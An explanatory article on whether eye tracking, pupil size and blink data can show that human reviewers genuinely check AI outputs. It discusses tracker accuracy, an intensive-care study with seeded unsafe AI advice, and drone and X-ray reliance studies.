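# Eye tracking and pupil measurement as evidence that human reviewers attend to AI outputs

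## What an eye tracker records and what reviewing an AI requires

Eye tracking measures where a person looks and how their eyes move, today almost always with video cameras. Researchers have used it for more than a century, in fields from reading to surgery. Most modern trackers also record the width of the pupil, which changes with light and, slightly, with mental effort. Both measurements might help with the newer problem of finding out whether people who review the output of artificial intelligence (AI) pay attention to it.

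Many organisations assign a person to review an AI system's output and accept, correct or reject it. The software usually logs the item, the reviewer's name, the decision and the time. A reviewer who spent four minutes comparing a draft with its sources and then clicked "approve" leaves much the same entry as one who clicked out of habit. The time between clicks helps a little in telling them apart, but a long gap could mean careful reading or a phone call.

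Organisations rely on human review because AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, can take wrong actions that are hard or impossible to undo. No test before release can cover every sequence of actions, so somebody has to judge the work as it happens. Laws and company policies often require this too. But having a person in place does not make the oversight reliable. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) holds that an approval step people pass routinely supplies no oversight at all. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that organisations should measure whether people detect problems and how well they intervene, not merely whether the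 interface has an approval button.

Little is known about how people review AI outputs. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that experts consider reviewing outputs key to overseeing any AI system, but that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

One well-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. A reviewer may never open the document that would show the output is wrong, or may read the line that contradicts the machine and side with the machine anyway. An eye tracker could help to expose a reviewer who never opened the document, but one who read the line and discounted it would still have a good gaze record.

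### How a tracker finds the point of gaze

A head-worn eye tracker looks like a pair of glasses, with cameras facing the eyes and usually another facing the scene. In *Distribution of Globe Excursions Within the Orbits Monitored by Eye Tracking Glasses* (Zheng, Gentry and colleagues, 2025), 27 people wore one model, the Tobii Pro Glasses 3, during their ordinary activities. Each lens of that model holds two small cameras and eight infrared lights, which do not distract the wearer because infrared light is invisible.

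Under this light the eye has two landmarks, the pupil and the reflection from the cornea. The pupil appears as a dark disc because most of the light that enters it never comes back out. The cornea, the clear dome at the front of the eye, acts as a curved mirror and reflects a bright spot for each lamp. *RELAY*, a test of a laboratory tracker with an artificial eye, describes tracking both landmarks as the dominant approach in modern devices. The pupil centre shifts relative to the reflection when the eye rotates, but the two shift together when the head moves slightly in front of a fixed camera. Software can therefore use the line between them to separate eye rotation from small head movements, as Alecka, Serpa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon*.

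That still does not give the point of gaze. A person's line of sight differs from the direction in which the pupil points, by an amount that varies from person to person. No visible feature of the eye reveals this difference exactly, according to *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025). So the operator calibrates the tracker for each wearer by fitting its eye images to known gaze targets. The wearer looks at between one and 13 targets while the software records the eyes.

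In the simplest method the fit is a regression. Let u and v be the horizontal and vertical parts of the line from the reflection to the pupil centre. The software might then estimate the horizontal gaze position as

x = a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃uv + a₄u² + a₅v²

and choose the six coefficients that bring x closest to the targets. It does the same for the vertical position. Other trackers fit a three-dimensional model of the eyeball to the landmarks and extend its line of sight outwards. With either method a validation should follow, in which the wearer looks at known targets again and the operator measures the remaining error. Calibration and validation both assume that the wearer really looks at the targets. The fit also assumes that the glasses stay put, which is why slippage, their movement relative to the head, can spoil a recording that began well.

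Some newer glasses don't use the landmarks. In *A High-Level Description and Performance Evaluation of Pupil Invisible*, Tonsen, Baumann and Dierkes (2020) describe glasses made by their own company, Pupil Labs. A neural network estimates gaze direction directly from each pair of eye images, and the wearer needs no calibration. The company trained the network on images of many people looking at known points. In a test of 367 people, the average error was about 4 degrees, but an average over many people can hide a large, constant error in one of them. The network's errors are also hard to diagnose because there is no misplaced pupil outline to inspect.

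The company's later glasses, the Neon, are more accurate. Pupil Labs' *Neon Accuracy Test Report* (2026) gives a median error of 1.8 degrees without calibration and 1.3 degrees after an offset correction, in which the operator shifts all the gaze data by a constant amount.

A device that estimates gaze directly can report gaze data even when the eyes are closed, as Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) point out about the Pupil Invisible in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*. An unbroken stream of gaze positions from such a device does not, by itself, show that the wearer was awake.

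### From the glasses to the screen

The glasses record gaze as a position in the scene camera's image. Because that camera moves with the head, the same pixel may show the AI's answer at one moment and a coffee cup the next, so someone has to work out what was at that position. People can do this by hand, frame by frame, but it is slow. *gazeMapper* (Niehorster, Hessels and colleagues, 2025) cites a project in which manual coding took 62 hours, or about nine minutes for each minute of recording.

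Their own free software does the job with printed markers. The researcher fixes square black-and-white patterns of known size around the edge of the screen, and the software finds them in each frame of the scene video. By default it needs at least three in view. From the places of the markers in the video and on the screen it can compute a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that converts positions in one view of a flat surface into positions in another:

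(X, Y, W) = H · (x, y, 1)

Here x and y give the gaze position in the video, and the position on the screen is (X/W, Y/W).

Timing errors can distort this calculation. Niehorster and colleagues found that one system's eye data lagged behind its scene video by a median of 0.07 seconds. A head turning at 50 degrees a second covers 3.5 degrees in that time. To correct the lag, they have the wearer stare at a fixed target while shaking and then nodding the head. The gaze point should stay on the target throughout if the two recordings are synchronized. If it doesn't, the researcher can shift one recording in time until it does.

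To identify what content a reviewer looked at, the analyst needs both the correct screen position and a record of what the screen displayed at each moment. If the reviewer scrolls, the same spot holds a different sentence a second later.

A desk-mounted tracker avoids most of this work because its camera stays in a fixed place near the monitor and its output is already a position on the screen. Reviewers have to keep their heads within a limited space, or in some designs on a chin rest. The tracker does not record gaze at anything away from that monitor, such as a paper file, a second screen or a patient. This is probably the best argument for glasses, because the evidence that could prove an AI wrong is often elsewhere in the room.

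### Fixations, errors and missing data

Software next sorts the gaze positions into events. A fixation is a short period in which gaze stays on roughly one point, and a saccade is a fast eye movement from one fixation to the next. The eye normally makes three to five saccades a second. What counts as a fixation depends partly on the software's settings. Hooge and colleagues recommend a minimum fixation duration above 60 milliseconds and a minimum saccade size above 1 degree, and they warn that other settings can change the number and length of fixations.

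The analyst then assigns fixations to areas of interest, which are regions such as an AI advice panel or the source document beside it. An area drawn too small excludes fixations that belong to it, and one drawn too large includes fixations on its neighbours.

Whether a fixation ends up in the right area depends on accuracy, meaning how close the reported gaze is to the true gaze. Researchers state it as an error in degrees of visual angle, so a smaller number is better. The angle converts to a distance on the screen as follows:

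distance on screen = viewing distance × tan(angle)

At 65 cm, a normal distance for desk work, one degree is about 1.1 cm on the screen. Lines of ordinary text on a monitor are roughly half a centimetre apart, so an error of one degree is enough to record a reader's gaze two lines away from where they were looking.

Measured errors vary widely with test conditions. The last column below applies the formula at 65 cm so that the errors can be compared.

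| Test | Tracker | Error | Distance at 65 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alecka and colleagues: head on a chin rest, still targets | Tobii Pro Fusion (desk-mounted) | 1.23° | 1.4 cm |
| Same test | Neon (glasses) | 1.41° | 1.6 cm |
| Pupil Labs: uncalibrated, laboratory screen | Neon (glasses) | 1.8° | 2.0 cm |
| Simulated operating room: standing, moving target | Neon (glasses) | about 4.6° | 5.2 cm |
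| Same test | Tobii Pro Glasses 2 | about 8.6° | 9.8 cm |

Alecka and colleagues tested 46 people under close to ideal conditions and found only a small gap in accuracy between a desk-mounted tracker and eye-tracking glasses. The gap reversed on a white background, where the glasses had an error of 1.20 degrees and the desk-mounted tracker 1.35.

The operating-room figures come from *SurgGaze* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which 14 people stood 1.2 m from a 27-inch display and followed the tip of a surgical tool in a video. The average errors were 310 pixels for the Neon and 583 for the older Tobii glasses. The table gives these in degrees, calculated from the size of the display. (Wang and colleagues equate an error of 2 degrees with about 270 pixels, but that is the full width of a circle with a radius of 2 degrees. The offset in any one direction would be half as much.) Eyes may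 trail a moving target, so some of the error could come from the participants rather than the trackers. Even so, it seems unwise to rely on a manufacturer's figure in a workplace without validating the tracker there.

Most of these errors would be tolerable on a review screen with two broad panels side by side, but none would be tolerable for determining which line the reviewer read.

Precision is distinct from accuracy and describes how closely repeated gaze measurements agree while the eye is still. A precise but inaccurate tracker can produce a tight, convincing cluster of points on the wrong paragraph.

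Data loss is the share of expected gaze samples that the tracker fails to deliver. Nyström and colleagues give the example of a tracker that should record 100 samples a second but reports 90 valid ones and no invalid ones. Counting only the invalid samples would give a loss of zero, but the actual loss is 10%. Blinks alone can account for losses of up to about 10%.

Other losses depend on what the wearer is doing. Zheng and colleagues obtained usable data for 74% of their recording time, and for 94% after software filled short gaps and removed stray readings. Tracking usually failed when people looked down by more than about 25 degrees, because the upper eyelid covered part of the pupil. A reviewer checking a printed page on the desk may well look down that far. In the simulated operating room, the older Tobii glasses placed gaze on the screen in 67% of frames, against 93% for the Neon, mainly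 because the Tobii's scene camera had a narrower view and the screen markers fell outside it when the wearer's head tilted. In both cases, the missing data could include the moments of checking that an auditor wants to find.

The same eye images also allow pupillometry, the measurement of pupil size over time. Software counts the dark pixels of the pupil or fits an ellipse to its outline. Some devices convert the result to millimetres, including the Neon, according to Pupil Labs' *Neon Pupillometry Test Report* (2024). Hooge and colleagues stress that this is an estimate, because a pupil of constant size looks smaller to the camera when the eye turns away from it. Pupil size changes with the light in the room and on the screen, and mental effort adds a small dilation. Researchers therefore use it as a sign of cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited mental capacity. But pupil size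 alone can't show whether a reviewer's pupils widened over a difficult paragraph or a worrying text message.

### Six claims about a reviewer

Suppose an auditor has a good recording of a review session. The auditor might want it to support any of six claims, in rising order of strength:

1. The reviewer faced the screen.
2. The reviewer looked at the output.
3. The reviewer read the output.
4. The reviewer compared the output with evidence.
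5. The reviewer understood the output and what the evidence meant for it.
6. The reviewer would have caught an error.

Scene video alone can show whether the reviewer's head is facing the screen, but the eyes might be shut or pointed elsewhere. To show that the reviewer looked at the output, the auditor needs fixations inside the output's area of interest, from a tracker whose error is smaller than the gap to the next panel.

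Reading produces a pattern of fixations that advance along the lines, and detecting this pattern requires better accuracy than detecting a glance at a panel. Even a clear pattern is only a proxy for attention, which researchers cannot measure directly. People can attend to something other than what they are looking at, which is called covert attention, and readers can keep moving their eyes along the lines while thinking about something else.

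A reviewer can also read every word of an output without verifying it. Verification means comparing the output with the evidence that could show it to be wrong, so the eye tracker has to record gaze on that evidence too. Gaze that moves back and forth between an AI summary and the original report suggests that the reviewer is checking the summary, but it does not show that they compared the right passages.

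Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured the gaps between the later claims. They had 36 people wear gaze-recording glasses while working with an AI coding agent on short programming tasks. In 71 of the tasks with usable results, the agent's code passed the automatic checks despite containing an error that the researchers had planted. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of these tasks. They examined a relevant risk in 40, produced evidence that exposed the error in 35, and recognised it in 30. They fixed it in 28, two of them by other routes. An auditor who treated any extra checking as proof of a sound review would have been wrong in 37 of the 65 tasks.

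In one task, for example, the agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor running a sensible test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal the mistake. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. A reviewer who ran the wrong test and studied the result carefully would still look attentive on a gaze recording.

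Reviewers must also understand what they find. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the error but did not see what it meant. They also generally did not know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the error remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether eye movements could separate success from failure. Across all tasks, people made fewer fixations per minute when they fixed the error than when they did not (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one error and missed another made about seven more fixations per minute in the successful task. Time spent on the task, which any approval log could include, was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on those where they missed it, although repairing an error also takes time. The gaze measures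 described how often and how far the eyes moved, not what they landed on, so measures based on areas of interest might do better.

If an AI output was correct, no recording of the review session can show whether the reviewer would have caught an error. Seeded errors can provide that evidence, but it takes a good number of them. The share of errors that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in the billing task, so catching an easy error is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch a hard one.

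Each claim can also be true without the one before it. One of the 28 repairs came from simply inspecting the code, and an experienced doctor may recognise a wrong dose from memory without opening any source. A recording with no sign of verification therefore does not prove that the reviewer would have let an error through. The auditor can be more confident about reading. If the tracker worked well throughout and the reviewer's gaze never came near a page of text, the reviewer almost certainly did not read it.

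## Intensive-care doctors wearing eye-tracking glasses while reviewing AI advice

Researchers at Imperial College London recorded where intensive-care doctors looked while they reviewed AI advice, some of it deliberately dangerous. The doctors worked in a mock hospital ward, so the evidence that could prove the advice wrong was spread around a room. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports the gaze of the 19 doctors whose eyes the glasses could track. Both papers describe the same sessions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

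### Six patients and two dangerous recommendations

The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient.

Each doctor saw six patients in turn. They could read a handover note and a paper chart, watch a vital-signs monitor, examine a mannequin and question a nurse, played by a researcher who gave standard answers. They then prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a second opinion. After that, a large screen showed the AI's recommended doses with four explanations. The doctors prescribed again and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a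 machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. They gave each doctor four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the noradrenaline dose of a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Noradrenaline narrows blood vessels, so the heart has to pump against more resistance and more blood is pushed back through the leak. In a trial run, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. The unsafe recommendations therefore worked as seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the items to test whether a reviewer catches them.

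The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The second figure matters because a reviewer who stopped every recommendation would also catch all the unsafe ones. Some of the 29% was probably ordinary disagreement between doctors. Before seeing any advice, the tracked doctors chose fluid doses that differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour. Festor and colleagues also report 92% for unsafe advice, but that includes cases in which the doctor asked for a second opinion without stopping the dose.

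Unsafe advice had some effect even though most doctors would have stopped it. Their noradrenaline prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to follow the AI. Two doctors, both junior, gave way and accepted a dose they had just said they would stop. They had already reviewed the screen by then, so even a perfect gaze record of that review would not have revealed the bad decision that followed.

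### More looking at unsafe advice

The tracked doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen in unsafe cases, 37% more than the 704 in safe ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 861 to 1,063 and 593 to 814, do not overlap. Before the advice appeared, the doctors looked at the chart, monitor and mannequin about equally in safe and unsafe cases, so differences between the patients probably don't explain the gap.

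The doctors may have noticed something wrong and examined it. However, the researchers compared counts of fixations, not rates, so the count could also have risen because doctors who disagreed with the screen stood in front of it for longer while saying so. The nurse's arguments also lengthened one of the unsafe cases, and the researchers don't say in the main text of either paper whether they stopped counting before the arguments began.

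The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors were not trying to work out why the advice was unsafe. That may be too harsh, because the doctors had just studied the patient and committed themselves to a dose. If the screen then recommended five times as much, they could spot the error by comparing the recommendation with the dose they had in mind, and an eye tracker cannot record that comparison. When reviewers make their own decision first, gaze moving between the output and the evidence is a poor test of whether they verified the output.

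The four explanations beside the AI's doses covered:

- how much better the AI rated its doses than the alternatives
- how it expected a change of dose to affect the patient's risk of death
- which five pieces of patient data counted most
- which three past cases had influenced it most

Designers hope that such explanations will help people spot bad advice. The doctors made an average of 94 fixations on an explanation when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the increase in fixations on the AI screen almost entirely to the recommendation itself. But these averages seem to be for each explanation separately. If so, the four explanations together received about 76 more fixations when the advice was unsafe, or 30% of the increase.

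The confidence intervals for the explanations overlap, and the researchers calculated afterwards that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. The study therefore does not show that doctors ignored the explanations when the advice was dangerous. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely might not have helped.

### What 962 fixations could mean

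The count of 962 fixations on the AI screen looks high, even allowing that unsafe cases may have lasted longer than average. An average case lasted 5.4 minutes. If the doctor had looked only at the AI screen for that long, 962 fixations would be about three a second, within the normal range of three to five. But the advice appeared only after the doctor had read the notes, examined the patient and prescribed. If it was visible for half the case, the rate would be almost six a second, even if the doctor never looked away.

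The software's settings could be part of the reason. Pupil Labs' *Terminology* explains that the program groups gaze positions into a fixation if they stay within a set angle of one another for a set minimum time. The analyst also sets a maximum duration, and according to Pupil Labs' *Best Practices*, a maximum of 200 milliseconds would split one 400-millisecond fixation into two. The doctors' fixations on the mannequin averaged 135 milliseconds, which is short enough to suggest some splitting.

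Another possible reason is the layout of the exported data. Pupil Labs (2022) explained in a support chat that when the software assigns fixations to a marked surface such as a screen, it writes one row for each frame of scene video that a fixation spans. At 30 frames a second, a 400-millisecond fixation fills 12 rows. An analyst who mistook rows for fixations would count 962 fixations in about 32 seconds of looking and 704 in about 23 seconds, both believable times for reading a screen of doses and explanations. Neither paper shows that the team counted rows, but its data and code are public, so another researcher could check.

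The comparison between safe and unsafe advice would still be valid with either problem, if the team counted the same way for both. But a count of rows would measure how long doctors looked, not how many times their gaze settled. A count of 700 or 900 fixations is not a reliable sign that a reviewer was attentive.

### Blinks, influence and ratings

Nagendran and colleagues also used blink rate to measure attention. People usually blink less when they concentrate, and earlier research suggests that room brightness does not affect blinking the way it affects pupil size. The table lists the doctors' blink rates alongside the share of their gaze that fell on a region divided by the share of the scene video that the region filled. This ratio would be 1 by chance.

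| Region | Blinks per minute | Gaze relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Paper chart | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Patient mannequin | 14.7 | 1.3 |
| Vital-signs monitor | 15.2 | 12.5 |
| AI screen | 19.9 | 6.5 |

The doctors' blinks suggested that they concentrated hardest on the chart and least on the AI screen, but their gaze favoured the monitor and fell on the chart little more than expected by chance. The gaze measure is biased against anything people read close up, because it divides an object's share of gaze by its share of the scene video. If a doctor leans over a chart until it fills half the video, the ratio cannot rise above 2, even if the doctor never looks away.

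The blink rates have problems too. According to Pupil Labs' guide *Pupil Player*, the headset's software infers a blink when its confidence that it has found the pupil drops suddenly in both eyes and then recovers. If the software is already tracking the pupil poorly, it can miss real blinks. A doctor reading a paper chart probably looks down, where eye trackers often lose the pupil, so the low blink rate for the chart could partly be a tracking error. Talking may have raised the rate at the AI screen, because the doctors were answering questions at that stage and people tend to blink more when they talk.

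Blink rates also varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of 10.7 blinks a minute for the AI screen, more than half the average. An employer who set a maximum blink rate for attentive reviewers would mostly be sorting people by how often they usually blink. Comparing each reviewer's blink rate with their own usual rate on similar material would be fairer, but the Imperial study did not test whether that works. Festor and colleagues also found no significant correlation between eye-based measures of cognitive load and the estimated difficulty of the cases.

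To measure how far the advice moved a doctor, the researchers used this formula:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (AI's dose − first dose)

The influence score measures how far a doctor moves from their first dose towards the AI's recommendation, from 0 if they ignore the advice to 1 if they adopt it completely. A doctor who first prescribes 100 ml an hour, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150 scores 0.25. Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between this score and either fixations or blinks, for either drug, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. This is not very surprising, since a doctor may stare at a dose because it looks wrong or because they are about to copy it.

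They also cite an earlier experiment by Cao and Huang, in which people did a spatial reasoning task with help from an AI. Those who directed a larger share of their gaze at the AI's recommendation agreed with it more. An auditor who rewarded people for looking at the recommendation in that task would have tended to reward agreement.

The doctors rated the explanations from 0 to 4 for usefulness. They gave explanations in general an average of 3.2 but the past cases only 1.4. The past cases still drew more gaze relative to their size than any other explanation, at 6.1 times the level expected by chance, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 times for the others. They contained more text, so they probably took longer to read. The ratings did not correlate with the number of fixations for any of the four explanations. Nagendran and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust what people say about explanations.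 It is at least as good a reason not to treat looking as a measure of usefulness, because people also look for a long time at things they find hard to follow.

### The doctors whom the glasses could not track

The doctors wore a Pupil Core headset connected by cable to a laptop in a light backpack. To calibrate it, they looked at five markers on a laptop and then at nine on a 60-inch television, first from 1 metre and then from 2 metres.

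The distances matter because the scene camera sits a few centimetres from the eye and so sees each target from a slightly different direction. The difference grows as the target comes closer. If the operator calibrates at distance D, the error at another distance d is roughly

error in radians = b × (1/d − 1/D)

where b is the gap between the eye and the camera. With a gap of 3 cm, a calibration made at 1.5 metres would be about 3 degrees out for a chart held at 40 cm. Calibrating at several distances reduces the problem.

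At the start of every case, the doctors also pointed to the words they were reading on the handover note, so the researchers could check whether the recorded gaze fell in the right place. The check takes seconds, and a workplace could easily copy it. It should reveal a headset that has slipped badly, but it does not measure the error in degrees, and the researchers do not report that figure. It also tests gaze only at reading distance, not at a screen across the room.

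Pupil Labs recommends a formal validation after calibration and another at the end of the session. It also advises using the 2D method for people who can keep their heads still, because the method is very sensitive to slippage. The team chose this method even though the doctors walked around a ward. The size of the screen probably protected the main results. From 2 metres, each quarter of a 60-inch screen spans about 18 by 11 degrees, so an error of a few degrees would usually leave the gaze point in the correct quarter. The same error would be much more likely to put the gaze point outside a small AI panel in a hospital's record system.

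The researchers kept a doctor's gaze data only if the software could find the pupils, the calibration succeeded and the connection to the laptop held. Nineteen of the 38 doctors met all three conditions. Festor and colleagues saw no evidence that excluding the others biased the sample, and men made up about two-thirds of both the tracked doctors and the whole group. But doctors with at least five years' experience in intensive care made up 55% of the whole group and only 32% of those tracked. The team therefore had gaze data from about six of 21 senior doctors and 13 of 17 juniors. If seniority made no difference to tracking, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

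The researchers don't say why eye tracking failed for each doctor. Older doctors may be more likely to wear prescription glasses or to have eyelids that hide part of the pupil. Whatever the cause, the gaze results may not describe senior doctors well, because juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and seniors in 28%.

An employer who wants to check every reviewer cannot leave out half of them, as a study can. Suppose the glasses can track only half the team, and 90% of that half look at the required evidence. The true share for the whole team could then be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The employer could take the untracked reviewers off review work, but at Imperial that would have removed most of the senior doctors. If the employer exempted untracked reviewers from monitoring instead, anyone who disliked it could avoid it by deliberately looking away from the targets during calibration.

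It would probably be better to test everyone with seeded errors and use gaze as extra evidence where the glasses work. A missing gaze record should not count against a reviewer.

Newer glasses that need no calibration should exclude fewer people than the Pupil Core did, but they could also make poor tracking harder to notice. When calibration fails, the operator knows the data would be poor. Glasses without that step can produce a gaze point for nearly every wearer, including those for whom it is badly wrong, so the employer would still have to validate the glasses on each person.

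### From looking to catching errors

The gaze data support the first two of the six claims an auditor might make about a reviewer, namely that the tracked doctors faced the screen and looked at the output. The data do not establish that the doctors read it, because the researchers counted fixations within regions and did not analyse how gaze moved along the lines. The data also do not show that the doctors compared the advice with the evidence in the room.

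The evidence for understanding and for catching errors comes from the doctors' decisions. As a group, they could clearly tell unsafe advice from safe advice. But the researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, so doctors would probably miss more errors that were closer to normal practice.

Two seeded errors are also too few to judge one doctor. A doctor who catches 83% of such errors in the long run would catch both about 69% of the time, but one who catches only half would still catch both 25% of the time.

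The most useful comparison for a gaze-based check would be between doctors who stopped an unsafe dose and doctors who let it through. The researchers do not report whether the two groups looked at the screen differently, and they probably had too few cases to detect a difference. The 19 tracked doctors faced 38 unsafe recommendations in total and, at the study's overall rate, would have let only six or seven through.

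No published follow-up by the team appears to fill this gap. *Clinical Evaluation Framework Using Behavioural & Visual Attention Read-Outs for Explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version of the gaze paper with the same main conclusions, not a second experiment. Ulster University has released a dataset, *Investigating the AI user interface preferences of imaging professionals* (2026), with the number and length of the professionals' fixations in a study of AI interfaces for chest X-rays. The study aims to find the best interface design, and the dataset's description mentions no seeded errors.

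## Drone monitors, image readers and commanders whose checking is scored from gaze

The intensive-care study counted fixations but did not use them to judge whether a doctor had checked the advice. Other researchers have tried to get closer to such a judgment. They have classified how far drone monitors rely on an AI's alarms, counted how often readers of chest X-rays look back and forth between the AI's answer and the image, and built a display that prompts military commanders who have not looked at an important change.

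### Checking an alarm against one number

Drone monitoring suits gaze measurement because the evidence needed to check an AI's output is often a single reading at a fixed place on the screen. If an AI warns that a drone's battery is low, the person monitoring the drone can verify the warning with one glance at the battery level.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RelEYEance*, recorded the eye movements of people who monitored drones while an AI suggested alarms. The researchers define appropriate reliance as a good trade-off between deciding fast and verifying the AI's suggestions, over-reliance as verifying too little, and under-reliance as verifying for so long, or disregarding the AI so often, that people lose the benefit of its help. Gaze patterns related to verification distinguished the three kinds of reliance, and the team built a model from these patterns. In a second user study,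 the model reliably detected over-reliance and under-reliance while people were still working. Software could use such a model to display a message when somebody stops checking.

A monitor who accepts a correct alarm gets the right answer whether or not they looked at the battery level, so only the gaze record shows whether they looked. Most outputs of a good AI system are correct, so an auditor who examines only mistakes has very little evidence of whether monitors are checking.

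Developers of a model of this kind have to define over-reliance. If they define it as accepting a false alarm, the model learns nothing from people who blindly accept correct alarms. If they define it as accepting an alarm without looking at the evidence, gaze will predict it well, but partly because the definition already depends on where people look. An employer should therefore ask how the developers labelled their examples before relying on a figure for the model's accuracy.

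The share of warnings that are false also depends on how common over-reliance is. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are over-reliant, a model that detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 80 over-reliant decisions and 90 sound ones. More than half its warnings would then go to people who had checked properly. That may be tolerable if the warning is a brief message on the screen, but it would be a poor basis for disciplining anyone.

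### Less looking and better detection

A separate drone experiment from the same laboratory shows that a short look can be a badly misleading sign of trust, even though a person who trusts a machine has less reason to watch it. In *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, Wu and Feit (2025) had 28 people watch four simulated drones on a desktop monitor. Each drone had eight readings, such as battery level, wind speed and altitude, so there were 32 on the screen.

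In each of 64 events, one reading became dangerous for 15 seconds, for example because a battery fell below 10% or a rotor stopped. Participants pressed the space bar when they noticed. The software highlighted the dangerous reading in yellow in 33 of the events. The gaze figures in the table cover only the events that participants detected.

| Measure | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
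| Events detected | 96% | 75% |
| Average response time | 1.3 s | 5.2 s |
| Fixations on the dangerous reading | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Time spent looking at it | 5.4 s | 8.0 s |
| Return looks | 2.2 | 2.7 |

People looked less at the highlighted readings and detected more of the events, presumably because the highlights saved them a search. Wu and Feit add that people may have examined the highlighted readings less thoroughly, which could matter in a task where highlights are sometimes wrong. But looking time would have fallen even if participants trusted the display equally in both conditions.

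Participants responded to highlighted events after an average of 1.3 seconds but spent 5.4 seconds looking at the reading, so at least 4 seconds of looking came after they pressed the space bar. For the other events, at least 2.9 of the 8.0 seconds of looking came after the response. An auditor who adds up all the looking during an item will include a lot that could not have influenced the decision, so the count should stop when the reviewer decides.

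Participants also had to keep track of the other readings, and the software regularly stopped the task to ask about two of them. During highlighted events they made an average of 1.3 fixations on the readings they would be asked about, compared with 2.6 during events without a highlight. Yet their scores on the questions were almost the same, at 0.49 and 0.51 out of 1. Half as much looking did not measurably reduce what they knew. (Only five of the 20 question breaks fell during highlighted events, so the experiment could easily have missed a small loss.)

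Results from the experiments already described also differ on whether looking more at the AI's advice goes with agreeing with it. It did in Cao and Huang's spatial reasoning task, but the intensive-care doctors looked more at dangerous advice and rejected most of it.

Part of the confusion comes from counting different things, such as looks at the AI's answer and looks at the evidence. Someone who trusts an AI may read its answer at length and skip the evidence, while someone who distrusts it may go straight to the evidence or study the answer for flaws. The assumption that less looking means more trust is therefore most plausible for looks at the evidence, and only when the same person reviews similar items. Even then, the person may look less because they are getting faster or bored. De Lillo's *CXC* describes a project on how perceived risk affects both trust in an AI and the cross-checking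 of its outputs, with data collection for the first main study due to begin in autumn 2026.

### Counting switches between the output and the evidence

The number of gaze switches is a more specific measure of checking than looking time. Software lists the areas of interest in the order the reviewer fixates on them, then counts each move between the AI output and the evidence. A reader who looks at the AI's answer, the X-ray, the answer again and the X-ray again has made three switches. The idea is that people can hold only a little detail in mind, so they usually have to look back and forth to compare two things.

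*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* applies this measure to people reading chest X-rays with an AI's help. Researchers have often evaluated medical AI explanations by people's reported trust or final decisions. The paper argues that neither shows whether people go back to the image when the AI's output deserves scrutiny. The study compared readers' behaviour with and without "verifiable" explanations, which give cues that readers can check against the image.

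The figures below are for cases where the AI's advice was wrong. They come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the study by OwnYourAI, a company that sells help with introducing such explanations.

| Measure | No explanation | Verifiable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches between AI output and image | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time spent looking at the image | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |
| Accepted the advice without verifying it | 37.5% | 31.0% |
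| Verified the advice, then rejected it | 17.3% | 25.0% |

With the explanations, switches rose by 41% but time on the image rose by only 20%. Readers therefore looked at the image more often, and each visit was about 15% shorter on average. They may have been checking several specific points in turn. But people will also look at the lower left lung if an explanation mentions it, whether or not they judge what they see.

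Comparing wrong advice with correct advice would help separate these possibilities. If the wording or layout of the explanation causes the extra switches, they should appear just as often when the advice is correct. If readers switch more because they suspect an error, the increase should be larger when the advice is wrong.

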